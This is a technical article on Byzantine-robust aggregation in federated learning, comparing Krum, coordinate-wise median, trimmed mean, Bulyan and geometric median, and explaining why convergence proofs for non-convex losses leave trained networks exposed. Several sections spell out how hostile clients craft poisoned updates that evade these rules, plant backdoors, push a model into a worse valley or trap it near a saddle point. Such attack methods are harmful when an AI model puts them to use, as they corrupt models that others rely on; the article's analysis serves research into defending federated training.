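# Why Byzantine-robust aggregation fails to protect non-convex federated training: the evidence from model-poisoning attacks

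## Federated training, robust aggregation rules and the attackers they face

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Clients such as phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. The paper focused on mobile phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check whether a change came from honest training, and a client that malfunctions or is controlled by an attacker can send anything.

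Byzantine-robust aggregation rules address this problem by replacing the average of the clients' updates with a statistic, such as a median, that a hostile minority should not be able to move far. The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where Lamport and colleagues used it in 1982 for components that may behave in any way, including the most harmful. Proofs support many of these rules, but researchers have repeatedly built attacks that ruin neural networks trained under them or plant hidden behaviour in them. One possible explanation is that the loss of a neural network is non-convex, while some of the proofs assume a convex one. Other possible explanations are noise in the updates, the huge number of parameters, differences between honest clients' data, and attackers with goals that the proofs do not consider.

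### One round of training

FederatedAveraging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, trains a global model in rounds. The server stores the model as a list of d parameters and, in each round, sends it to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. For each small batch of examples, it computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. After one or more passes over its data, the client uploads the resulting parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

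A client's update is the change it sends. If every client takes a single step, the update amounts to a gradient, and most of the early proofs treat this case. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that, for the rules they study, it makes no difference whether clients send models or gradients.

Averaging gives no protection against a malicious client. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted clients are honest, and their changes to one parameter add up to 4.5, an average of 0.5. The tenth wants the average of all ten to be −3, so it sends 10 × (−3) − 4.5 = −34.5, and the server computes (4.5 − 34.5)/10 = −3. The same calculation works for any target and in all d parameters at once. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general result that if the server combines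 updates with fixed non-zero weights, a single client can make the outcome any vector it likes. To hit the target exactly, the client must know the other updates. Otherwise, it can still outweigh them by sending a vector a million times longer than usual.

### Five robust rules

Write $u_1,\dots,u_n$ for the updates of the n clients in a round, f of which are hostile. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and found that two colluding clients defeat it. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates. The other sends that centre, which then has the smallest sum. Their own rule, Krum, therefore counts only near neighbours. The server gives each update the score

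$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|u_i-u_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to $u_i$, and takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round. The proof needs 2f + 2 < n, so that among 100 clients Krum can withstand 48 hostile ones.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) puts this limit at anything short of half, which slightly overstates what the original Krum rule tolerates. Krum keeps only one update, and practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a robustness guarantee for slightly modified versions of both rules whenever f < n/2. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the error of Krum and Multi-Krum relative to the spread of the honest updates.

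Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median the server takes, for every parameter k, the ordinary median of the n values that the clients sent:

$$g_k=\mathrm{median}\{u_{1,k},\dots,u_{n,k}\}.$$

For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean it removes the largest and the smallest fraction β of these values and averages the rest, a set $U_k$:

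$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x.$$

Both rules require f < n/2, which allows up to 49 hostile clients in 100. The trimmed mean also requires β to be at least f/n, so the server needs an upper bound on f before it can trim. Krum needs this bound too, but the median does not, as Xie and colleagues stress in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018). "Trimmed mean" refers to several rules in this literature. Besides the version of Yin and colleagues, Baruch and colleagues list two others, one that keeps the n − f values nearest the median and one that keeps the nearest n − 2f.

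El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) to address a weakness of Krum in high dimensions. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates scatter around their mean with variance 1 in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about two million. An update that equals the mean except in one parameter, where it is off by 1,000, is also at a squared distance of about two million from an honest update, so Euclidean distance alone does not distinguish it from the honest ones.

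So Bulyan adds a check on each parameter. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f of them. It then computes

$$g_k=\frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{x\in M_k}x,$$

where $M_k$ contains the n − 4f selected values for parameter k that lie nearest to their median. The extra safety costs tolerance: Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, or at most 24 hostile clients in 100.

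The geometric median is much older than federated learning. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates,

$$g=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y-u_i\|.$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of distances to the clients' gradients. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would instead give the plain average, and the squaring gives distant points much more influence. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) adapts the geometric median to distributed training: the server divides the gradients into batches, averages each batch and takes the geometric median of those averages. The method tolerates f hostile clients out of n as long as 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n for some small fixed ε > 0. However, a single hostile client corrupts the average of its whole batch.

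*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) applies the geometric median directly to the clients' models. It computes the median with a few calls to secure averaging, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only totals to the server, and uses about three times the communication of a plain average. The rule tolerates hostile clients with less than half of the total weight, but its guarantee weakens well before that point. If the hostile share is θ, the geometric median lies at most 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times as far from any chosen point as the farthest honest update does. That factor is 3.3 for two hostile clients in seven and 11 for a share of 45%.

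### Three of the rules on seven updates

In a simple example, seven clients train a model with two parameters. Five honest clients send (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 3), whose average is (2.4, 3.0). In a crude attack, the two hostile clients both send (−20, −20).

Krum uses 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. For (3, 3), the three smallest squared distances are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to a score of 5. The other honest updates score 8, 8, 8 and 11, and the hostile ones score 1,938 each, so the server selects (3, 3). For the median, the server sorts the first parameter as −20, −20, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and takes the fourth value, 2; the second parameter gives 3. For the trimmed mean, the server drops two values at each end and averages the other three, which are 1, 2 and 2 for the first parameter and 2, 3 and 3 for the second.

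Now let the hostile clients be more careful and both send (1, 2). Each of these values also occurs in an honest update.

| Rule | Result, hostile at (−20, −20) | Distance from honest average | Result, hostile at (1, 2) | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−4.0, −3.6) | 9.2 | (2.0, 2.7) | 0.5 |
| Krum | (3, 3) | 0.6 | (1, 2) | 1.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 3) | 0.4 | (2, 3) | 0.4 |
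| Trimmed mean | (1.7, 2.7) | 0.8 | (1.7, 2.7) | 0.8 |

Against the crude attack, every robust rule does far better than the average, which moves the model backwards. Under the careful attack, Krum selects a hostile update. The two hostile updates are identical and lie close to (1, 3) and (2, 2), so each has a score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, lower than that of any honest update. The plain average now does better than both Krum and the trimmed mean. The median and trimmed mean each give the same result under both attacks because they depend only on the rank of the low values. The trimmed mean still leans towards the attacker because the server removes two high values along with two low ones, and the high ones are honest.

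Bulyan could not run on this example at all. With two hostile clients it needs at least eleven in total.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Fang and colleagues study untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to make many errors on all inputs, for instance to make a competitor's service unusable. Baruch and colleagues find this goal uninteresting in practice because the server can detect the collapse in accuracy and start blocking clients. A targeted attack is harder to detect because the attacker seeks specific wrong answers on certain inputs and leaves overall accuracy intact. When a trigger or a particular kind of input causes the wrong answer, the attack is called a backdoor. For example, a small square in the corner of an image makes the network read any digit as a 4.

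The share of hostile clients must stay below one half, because otherwise the server cannot tell from the updates which group is honest. An attacker can reach a given share by taking over real clients or registering fake ones. When the server samples clients, the conditions above must hold among those taking part in each round. Suppose one client in ten is hostile in a very large population and the server draws ten clients per round. Krum can withstand three hostile clients among ten, but about 1.3% of rounds will include four or more. Krum's guarantee does not hold in those rounds, even though the overall share of hostile clients is far below the limit.

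The papers differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues let hostile clients see every honest update, know the server's rule and collude, and Chen and colleagues also let them know all the training data and the server's random choices. These assumptions suit a proof, because a guarantee against a stronger attacker covers weaker ones, but a real attacker is unlikely to know this much. Fang and colleagues use the full-knowledge case to estimate the worst possible damage. In their partial-knowledge setting, the attacker sees only the data and models of the clients it controls. They separately vary whether it knows the aggregation rule. If it does not, it guesses a rule and crafts its updates against that, hoping they also work against the real one. Baruch and colleagues also restrict the attacker to its own clients. It can use these clients to estimate the mean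 and spread of everybody's updates because the paper assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution.

Attackers also differ in how freely they can choose an update. Pillutla and colleagues grade this from weak to strong. An attacker may only be able to alter its clients' data before training begins, or it may alter the data anew in each round after looking at the current model. In both cases this is data poisoning: the clients still train faithfully, so the server receives updates that some dataset really would produce. A stronger attacker replaces the training step and sends any vector it likes, which is model poisoning. Pillutla and colleagues keep the word "Byzantine" for a client that can also cheat inside the cryptographic averaging protocol, and they claim no protection against it. Most other authors call a client Byzantine as soon as it can send any vector, and that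 is the usual sense. (Usage of "data poisoning" varies too; Baruch and colleagues treat it as another name for backdooring.)

The proofs thus assume an attacker with extensive knowledge and freedom. However, they address only whether the attacker can prevent training from converging, and a network with a backdoor can still converge.

### Honest clients that disagree

Honest updates differ for two reasons. The first is noise, because each client computes its gradient on a random batch of examples. The standard deviation of this noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The second is heterogeneity. People type different messages and photograph different things, so their clients would send different updates even if each used all its data. Larger batches therefore don't reduce heterogeneity. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measure it as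 the average squared distance between each honest client's full gradient and the mean of those gradients, and assume that it never exceeds some number G².

Heterogeneity makes hostile updates harder to detect. The client that sent (4, 3) in the example may belong to someone with unusual data, and the server cannot tell such a person from a cautious attacker. Robust rules also introduce error when there is no attacker. The median of skewed honest values differs from their mean, and Krum uses only one client's update, so clients that differ from the majority lose influence on the model.

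### The shape of the loss

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In two dimensions, one can picture the graph as a bowl. Every local minimum is a global one, so going downhill leads towards the lowest loss from any starting point. Some proofs assume strong convexity, meaning that the bowl curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola and so has a single lowest point. A constant error in the gradient then shifts the point where training settles by at most the size of the error divided by that parabola's curvature.

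Non-convex losses can have several valleys. The function w⁴ − 2w² has minima at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0. Adding a tilt of 0.4w makes the left valley about 1.41 deep and the right one only 0.61. Gradient descent ends in the valley on the side of the hump where it starts, and a small push near the top is enough to change the outcome. Once the push stops, honest gradients lead the model to the bottom of whichever valley it is in.

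A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, such as either valley floor or the top of the hump. A loss with more than one parameter can also have saddle points, which are minima in some directions and maxima in others. The function x² − y² has one at (0, 0), where the surface rises along x and falls along y. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because the gradient there is almost zero, and the server cannot distinguish a saddle from a minimum by the gradient alone. Finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general, so proofs for neural networks usually show only convergence to a stationary point.

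In non-convex training, averaging clients' models can produce a bad model even when every client is honest. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged their parameters. The averaged model performed poorly when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated training relies on the second result, since all clients start each round from the same global model.

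### From one round to a trained network

How good is a robust rule? Allouah and colleagues express the answer in one number, κ. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any subset S of n − f of them with average $\bar u_S$,

$$\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2.$$

If S is the set of honest clients, the left side is the squared aggregation error and the right side is κ times the spread of the honest updates. In the seven-client example, the spread is 1.44 and Krum's squared error under the careful attack is 2.96, so its κ must be at least about 2.1.

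No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 when 20 of 100 clients are hostile and 4.5 when 45 are. The rules in use exceed this minimum. With 20 hostile clients in 100, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put κ between 1.6 and 7.8 for a version of Krum with a slightly different number of neighbours, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 80. These values do not depend on d, but the spread that κ multiplies grows with d because each additional parameter adds its own variance to the sum.

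The coefficient bounds the distance, in a single round, between the vector the server computed and the one it would have computed from honest clients alone. Convergence proofs extend this bound over many rounds, but they guarantee only that training reaches an approximate stationary point of the honest clients' loss. If the loss is non-convex, that point may be a good minimum, a poor one or a saddle. It can also be a network with a backdoor, because honest clients' data need not contain the trigger.

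## What convergence proofs guarantee with and without convexity

A convergence proof first bounds the aggregation error in each round, then bounds the harm that errors of that size can do over many rounds of gradient descent. Convexity matters only after the per-round error is bounded, when it determines what a small gradient implies about the trained model.

### From a bounded error to a small gradient

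Suppose the loss F is smooth, so that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance, and let the server take steps of size 1/L. Write $g_t$ for the honest mean gradient in round t and $g_t+e_t$ for the server's aggregate. Then

$$F(w_{t+1})\;\le\;F(w_t)-\frac{\|g_t\|^2-\|e_t\|^2}{2L}.$$

The loss falls in every round in which the gradient is longer than the error. Since it cannot fall below its minimum F*, adding up T rounds gives

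$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\|g_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{T}+\frac1T\sum_{t}\|e_t\|^2.$$

The term with F* approaches zero as training goes on, but the average squared error remains. If every error has norm at most 0.1, then after enough rounds the average squared gradient norm is at most about 0.01, so the gradient norm is at most about 0.1 in at least one round. The argument works for both convex and non-convex losses, and it bounds only the gradient.

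### Krum and the noise condition

For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues require that the server's output R point, on average, in roughly the right direction: its inner product with the true gradient g must satisfy

$$\langle \mathbb{E}R,\,g\rangle\;\ge\;(1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2>0$$

for some angle α below 90°. They also limit how widely the output may scatter around its mean.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum selects a hostile update. Its score is then no higher than that of any honest update. Each honest update has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other updates outside its neighbourhood. At most f of those are hostile, so at least one honest update lies farther away than all the neighbours, including any hostile ones. Distances between honest updates therefore limit every honest score, which in turn limits how far the selected hostile update can be from the true gradient.

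This argument works only if honest updates are close together compared with the length of the gradient. With σ² as the average variance of an honest update per parameter, the proof requires

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma<\|g\|,\qquad \eta^2=2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

√d·σ is the typical length of the noise in one client's update. For 100 clients of which 20 are hostile, η is about 36, so the true gradient must be at least 36 times as long as that noise. If the two are equally long, each client has to enlarge its batch about 1,300-fold, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Part of this requirement comes from a loose bound in the proof. Even without hostile clients η is 14, because the proof adds up a bound for every honest client although Krum selects only one update. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would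 suffice.

Their convergence theorem covers non-convex losses. It assumes that the noise condition holds at every point, that step sizes shrink suitably, and that the loss is "convex enough" far from the origin to keep the model from drifting away. Under these assumptions, the gradient converges to zero with probability one. However, because the gradient goes to zero near a stationary point, the noise condition cannot hold there unless the noise also vanishes. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret the theorem as convergence to a region where ‖g‖ ≤ η√d·σ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside that region, hostile clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice, perhaps keeping the model near a saddle point that looks like a minimum. With η = 36, a network trained on small batches could spend much of its training there. *Fall of Empires* (2019), which constructs hostile updates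 that turn Krum's expected output against the gradient, cites the noise condition in the simpler form cσ < ‖g‖, where c is a constant.

### The same error under three kinds of loss

Yin and colleagues treat noise differently. In their setting each client has a fixed set of N examples, all clients draw from the same distribution, and each honest client sends the full gradient on its own set. The bounds concern the population loss, which is the expected loss on fresh examples, so they cover generalisation as well as optimisation. Apart from factors that do not depend on f, n or N, and from logarithms, the trimmed mean has an error of size

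$$\Delta\;\approx\;\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

and the median adds a further 1/N because honest gradients may be skewed. A gradient computed on N examples misses the true one by about 1/√N, and hostile clients can hide within that scatter, with an effect proportional to their share. With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and 600 examples each, the hostile term is 0.008 and the sampling term 0.004. Recruiting more clients at the same hostile share shrinks only the sampling term, whereas more examples per client shrink both. For strongly convex losses a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

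Yin and colleagues bound the effect of Δ on gradient descent for three kinds of loss. In the table, μ is the strong-convexity constant (a lower bound on the loss's curvature) and r is the initial distance from the optimum. The last column gives the number of rounds the theorems prescribe if Δ = 0.01, L = μ = r = 1 and the loss starts 0.5 above its minimum.

| Loss | Quantity bounded | Bound | Rounds |
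|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Distance of the final model from the optimum | 4Δ/μ | 8 |
| Convex | Excess loss of the final model | 16rΔ(1 + Δ/2L) | 100 |
| Smooth, non-convex | Smallest gradient norm in any round | √2·Δ | 10,000 |

The same Δ appears in every row, so a non-convex loss does not let the attacker push a single aggregate any further than a convex one. But non-convexity does make training take longer, and the guarantee then covers a quantity that is much less informative about the model.

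### What a gradient of 0.1 implies

Suppose training ends with a gradient of norm at most D. If the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, then for any two points w and v

$$F(v)\;\ge\;F(w)+\langle\nabla F(w),\,v-w\rangle+\frac{\mu}{2}\|v-w\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at v = w − ∇F(w)/μ, which gives F* ≥ F(w) − ‖∇F(w)‖²/2μ. The excess loss is therefore at most D²/2μ. Strong convexity also makes the gradient norm at least μ times the distance from the optimum w*, so that distance is at most D/μ. With D = 0.1 and μ = 1, the model's loss is within 0.005 of the minimum and its parameters are within 0.1 of the optimum. For F(w) = ½w², both bounds hold with equality at w = 0.1.

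These bounds depend heavily on μ. If the loss curves only slightly, with μ = 0.01, the same gradient allows an excess loss of 0.5 and a distance of 10. The guarantee is weaker still if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Only the inequality F(w) − F* ≤ D·‖w − w*‖ then remains, so the excess loss can be large when the optimum is far away.

Without convexity, D does not bound the loss or the distance to the global minimum. For example, the tilted double valley w⁴ − 2w² + 0.4w has zero gradient at the bottom of its right valley, near w = 0.95, but the loss there is 0.8 above the global minimum, which is about 2 units to the left. The gradient is also zero at the top of the hump between the valleys, where the loss is 1.4 above the global minimum. Multiplying the function by 100 raises these gaps to 80 and 143, but both gradients remain zero.

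### One condition for many rules

Krum's angle condition and the statistical bounds of Yin and colleagues each suit particular rules. The coefficient κ of Allouah and colleagues, which bounds the squared aggregation error by κ times the spread of the honest updates, applies to all of them and unifies earlier criteria such as the one in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. If every honest client sends its full gradient, the spread is at most G², the bound on heterogeneity, so the squared error is at most κG². Allouah and colleagues then prove for any smooth loss, convex or not, that

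$$\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{T},$$

where F is the honest clients' average loss on their training data. The server cannot see the honest gradient, so it returns as $\hat w$ the model whose aggregate had the smallest norm.

With 20 hostile clients among 100, their formulas give a κ of 2.7 for the trimmed mean, 7.1 for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, and 8 for Krum. Even after unlimited training, the gradient norm may still be 3.3G under the trimmed mean and 5.7G under Krum. Bareilles and colleagues showed that some coefficients thought to be tight were loose, but their upper bound for Krum is 7.8, which barely changes the result. No algorithm can eliminate the error entirely, because a lower bound of order (f/n)·G² applies.

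If G = 0, the permanent error disappears and training approaches a true stationary point despite the hostile clients. But this case is easy, because all honest clients then send the same vector, and any sensible rule returns a vector that a majority of clients send.

For gradients computed on random batches, Allouah and colleagues have each client send its momentum, a running average of its gradients updated as m ← βm + (1 − β)g. The expected squared gradient is then at most 36κG² plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. This requires β to approach 1 as training gets longer, so that each client averages over more rounds. In this proof, heterogeneity therefore leaves a permanent error, but batch noise, which sets the size of Krum's almost flat region, does not.

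Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a gradient bound and a loss bound for the same algorithm. For smooth non-convex losses the average squared gradient settles at or below 90κG². To bound the loss they add the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$F(w)-F^*\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\mu}\,\|\nabla F(w)\|^2,$$

and the excess loss of the last model then settles at or below 45κG²/μ. Every strongly convex loss satisfies this condition, but so do some non-convex ones, such as x² + 3 sin² x, whose graph bends both ways and yet has a single stationary point. What the loss bound needs, then, is that every stationary point be a global minimum. A network's loss with even one poor local minimum fails the condition for every μ.

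### Sampled clients, local steps and rougher losses

Most of these results assume that every client sends one gradient in every round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove convergence to an approximate stationary point for smooth non-convex losses when the server samples clients and each takes several local steps. Suppose the server samples $n_s$ clients per round and sets its rule to tolerate $f_s$ hostile ones, where $f_s/n_s$ lies between f/n and one half. The number of hostile clients stays within $f_s$ in all T rounds, with probability at least p, if

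$$n_s\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}(f_s/n_s,\;f/n)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

For example, suppose 10% of the client population is hostile, training runs for 1,000 rounds, and the required probability is 99%. If the rule tolerates a hostile share of 40%, the server needs at least 37 clients per round, so 40 clients with $f_s$ = 16 would be enough. If 20% of the population is hostile, the server needs at least 111 clients per round.

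The permanent part of the squared gradient is then of order

$$\frac{f_s}{n_s}\left(\frac{v}{H}+G^2\right),$$

where H is the number of local steps and v the variance of a stochastic gradient, summed over all parameters. An honest update is roughly the sum of H gradients, so longer local training averages out noise, provided the steps are small enough to keep the local models from drifting apart. It does nothing about heterogeneity. The error also grows with the share the rule is set to tolerate, which in the example is four times the true hostile share.

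Chen and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the server assumes the wrong number of hostile clients. If it assumes too few, training can diverge. Their example of divergence satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so poor local minima are not the cause. If the server assumes too many, $\hat f$ when the true number is $f$, the best achievable error is proportional to $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$, which rises with $\hat f$.

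They tested this by training an image classifier with the trimmed mean on 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. When the server trimmed three values at each end, accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how unevenly the data were spread. When it trimmed four, accuracy was between 55% and 76%. With very uneven data and no hostile clients, trimming seven values at each end reduced accuracy from 66% to 43%. With nearly uniform data, the same trimming reduced accuracy by about two points.

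Smoothness is itself a strong assumption, which the double valley violates because its curvature grows without limit away from the centre. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, allow the curvature to grow in proportion to the gradient, a pattern that other researchers have observed along the training paths of neural networks. A steep slope could then move the model too far, so in their algorithm the server divides the aggregated momentum by its length and takes a step of fixed size. The smallest expected gradient norm over K rounds is at most a constant times $K^{-1/4}$, plus 4κG. (Their κ bounds the error itself instead of its square, so its values differ from those above.) Halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds. The second term does not shrink with more rounds and depends on heterogeneity, as in the earlier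 proofs, and the guarantee still concerns a stationary point.

### Why a valid bound can leave a network unprotected

Attacks can ruin trained networks without refuting these theorems, because an attack refutes a theorem only if it satisfies all the assumptions and still pushes the bounded quantity above the bound. Fang and colleagues note that the error rates hold for any Byzantine behaviour, and therefore under their own attacks, even though those attacks sharply raise the test error of the trained models. The theorems and the experiments are compatible because what the proofs cover differs in three ways from what a user of the model needs.

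In the non-convex case, the theorems bound the gradient, but users care about accuracy. Suppose a network with tanh units sorts images into ten equally common classes and all its parameters are zero. Its gradient is zero, so it satisfies every non-convex guarantee above, but it gives each class the same probability and is right 10% of the time. Honest training would normally move away from such a point, but a bound on the gradient does not rule out an attacker steering the model towards one. Several of the theorems also apply to the round with the smallest gradient or a round picked at random, whereas practitioners usually deploy the last model.

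Constants are the next gap. The usual notation for error rates hides them, so that, as Fang and colleagues point out, 1/√N and 100/√N count as the same rate. In the rates of Yin and colleagues the notation also hides the number of parameters. Their theorems for the median require, among other things, that

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(\cdots)}{n-f}}<\frac12,$$

where the logarithm grows with the total amount of data. For a network with a million parameters this takes more than four million honest clients, so with 100 clients the theorem does not apply at all. The trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound is proportional to d. Allouah and colleagues removed d from the coefficients of both rules, although it can return through the spread of the updates.

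Bounds with explicit constants can also be a poor guide to how a rule performs. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour mixing to strengthen existing rules. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before it applies the rule. This lowers the proven κ when the hostile share is small. With four hostile clients among 17, however, the upper bound on κ for Krum rises from 8.7 to about 24, which makes the guarantee almost three times weaker. Yet in their tests on handwritten digits with the same client numbers and very uneven data, mixing raised Krum's worst accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70%.

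Finally, the assumptions may fail for neural networks. Most of the proofs assume that the variance of honest gradients is bounded everywhere, and the trimmed-mean theorems also assume that extreme values are very rare. Yin and colleagues calculate the variance for a simple linear regression and find that it grows with d and with the squared distance from the optimum. It stays bounded only because they restrict the parameters to a bounded region. Bolatov and colleagues outline how to extend their proof to noise with infinite variance but do not work it out in full.

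The bound G² on heterogeneity can fail just as easily. If one client's loss is w²/2 and another's is w², their gradients are w and 2w, and the gap between them grows without limit as w does. No finite G can bound this gap, even though both losses are strongly convex and have the same minimum.

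## Proofs of failure that depend on a non-convex loss

For non-convex losses, the convergence theorems guarantee only an approximate stationary point. An attacker can therefore influence which stationary point training reaches while staying within the theorems' error bounds.

### A temporary push between two valleys

A made-up loss with one parameter illustrates how a temporary attack can do lasting damage:

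$$F(x)=\frac{x^4}{4}-\frac{x^2}{2}-0.2x.$$

The loss F has a good minimum near x = 1.09, where its value is −0.46, and a worse one near x = −0.88, where its value is −0.06. A local maximum at x = −0.21 separates them. Suppose the model has converged to the good minimum and hostile clients then add a constant b to the aggregate in every round. The server steps along −(F′(x) + b), so x keeps falling as long as F′(x) + b is positive.

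Between the two minima, the honest gradient F′(x) = x³ − x − 0.2 opposes the push most strongly at x = 0.58, where it equals −0.585. A bias of 0.5 is too weak to overcome this, so the model moves only from 1.09 to 0.79 and returns when the attack stops. A bias of 0.6 takes the model over the hump in about 180 steps of size 0.1. Honest gradients then lead it down to −0.88, where it stays even if every client is honest from then on.

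On the strongly convex loss ½(x − 1.09)², a bias of 0.6 moves the model to 0.49 and raises the loss by 0.18 while the attack lasts. The model returns to 1.09 after the attack ends, so in this example convexity makes the harm temporary but doesn't prevent it.

Crossing the hump takes a large bias, and a robust rule whose error never exceeds 0.1 would prevent it. An attacker needs a much smaller bias if the model is already at a point where the honest gradient is small.

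### Trapping a model near a saddle point

In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) assume that a robust rule keeps the aggregate within a distance Δ of the true gradient, and they let the attacker choose any vector within that distance. Wherever the true gradient is shorter than Δ, the attacker can make the aggregate zero, and the model stops updating. If Δ allows more error than this requires, the attacker can also steer the model back towards the saddle point, which creates a fake local minimum far from any real one.

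Their one-dimensional example compares two losses, (w − 1)² and (w² − 1)²/4. The second is non-convex and, apart from a constant, is the double valley above without its tilt. Its minima at −1 and 1 are equally good, but training can get stuck on the hump at 0. The gradient, w³ − w, is at most Δ in size for every w between −Δ and Δ. If training starts at a random point between −r and r, the attacker can stop it immediately with probability Δ/r, or with certainty if r ≤ Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the trapped model's loss is about 0.25 above the minimum. On the convex loss, the same attacker can hold the model at most 0.05 from the optimum, where the loss is 0.0025 above the minimum.

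The other example is a saddle in two dimensions, with the loss ½w₁² − ½λw₂² near the origin. Exact gradient descent multiplies w₂ by the same factor greater than one in every step, so it leaves the saddle from almost any starting point. But the gradient along w₂ has length λ|w₂|, and if this is at most Δ, the attacker can replace it with zero. Then w₂ never changes, while w₁ shrinks towards zero. For a starting point drawn uniformly from a disc of radius r, the probability of getting stuck is

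$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin q+q\sqrt{1-q^2}\right),\qquad q=\frac{\Delta}{\lambda r},$$

as long as q < 1. At q = 0.5 it is 61%. Starting on the edge of the disc lowers this to 33%, and if q ≥ 1 the model never escapes.

This also explains why standard methods for escaping saddles fail. When the gradient is nearly zero, perturbed gradient descent moves the model a small random distance, continues from there and checks whether the loss has dropped. If the displacement is small compared with Δ/λ, the model stays inside the trap. The check is also unreliable, because the server would have to get the loss values from the clients.

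Both examples assume that the attacker can reach every vector within Δ, which some aggregation rules may not allow. With the median, the attacker can shift the result only if the honest clients disagree. Suppose seven honest clients near a saddle report slopes of −0.5, −0.3, −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 in the direction of descent, an average of −0.05. Two hostile clients report 0. The median of the nine values is 0, so the model does not move in that direction. If all seven honest clients had reported −0.05, the median would be −0.05 whatever the hostile clients sent. The attack therefore depends on noise or heterogeneity as well as on the shape of the loss.

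### ByzantinePGD

Yin and colleagues answer the attack with an algorithm called ByzantinePGD, which works with any robust rule that has an error bound Δ:

1. The server runs gradient descent with the robust rule until the norm of the aggregate is at most 3Δ.
2. It moves the model to a random point within distance r and runs a limited number of further robust steps from there.
3. If the model travels a distance of at least R from that random point, the server concludes that it has left a saddle and returns to step 1.
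4. Otherwise, the server goes back to the original point and draws a new displacement. After Q failed attempts, it outputs the original point.

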